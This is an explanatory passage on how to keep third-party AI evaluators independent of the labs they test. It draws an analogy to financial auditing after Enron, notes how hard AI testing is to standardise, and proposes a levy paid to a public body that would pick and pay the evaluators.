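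Financial auditing shows that being paid by the audited company doesn't necessarily destroy an auditor's independence. Listed American companies pay their own auditors, but directors from outside management choose them. The auditors can't own shares in the client, a public oversight board inspects their work, and a company that changes auditors must promptly tell investors. Congress tightened these rules after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from other services to Enron than from the audit. In their open letter about outside business, the evaluators ask for a similar separation in AI.

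The comparison is limited because accountants have established standards for what a company's books should show, while AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything outside the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that broader evaluations of systems and groups of agents introduce so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". Without such standards, an evaluator with no ties to a lab could still be wrong about its models, and the lab could more easily dismiss an unwelcome finding by disputing the method.

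Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Labs could, for example, pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the evaluators and set their fees. A levy of 0.1 percent on a lab with $10 billion in revenue would raise $10 million a year. The lab would still fund the evaluations, but it could not reward evaluators for a favourable report or dismiss them for a harsh one. Evaluators would depend on the public body instead, so its budget and mission would need protection from governments that want their national AI companies to win.
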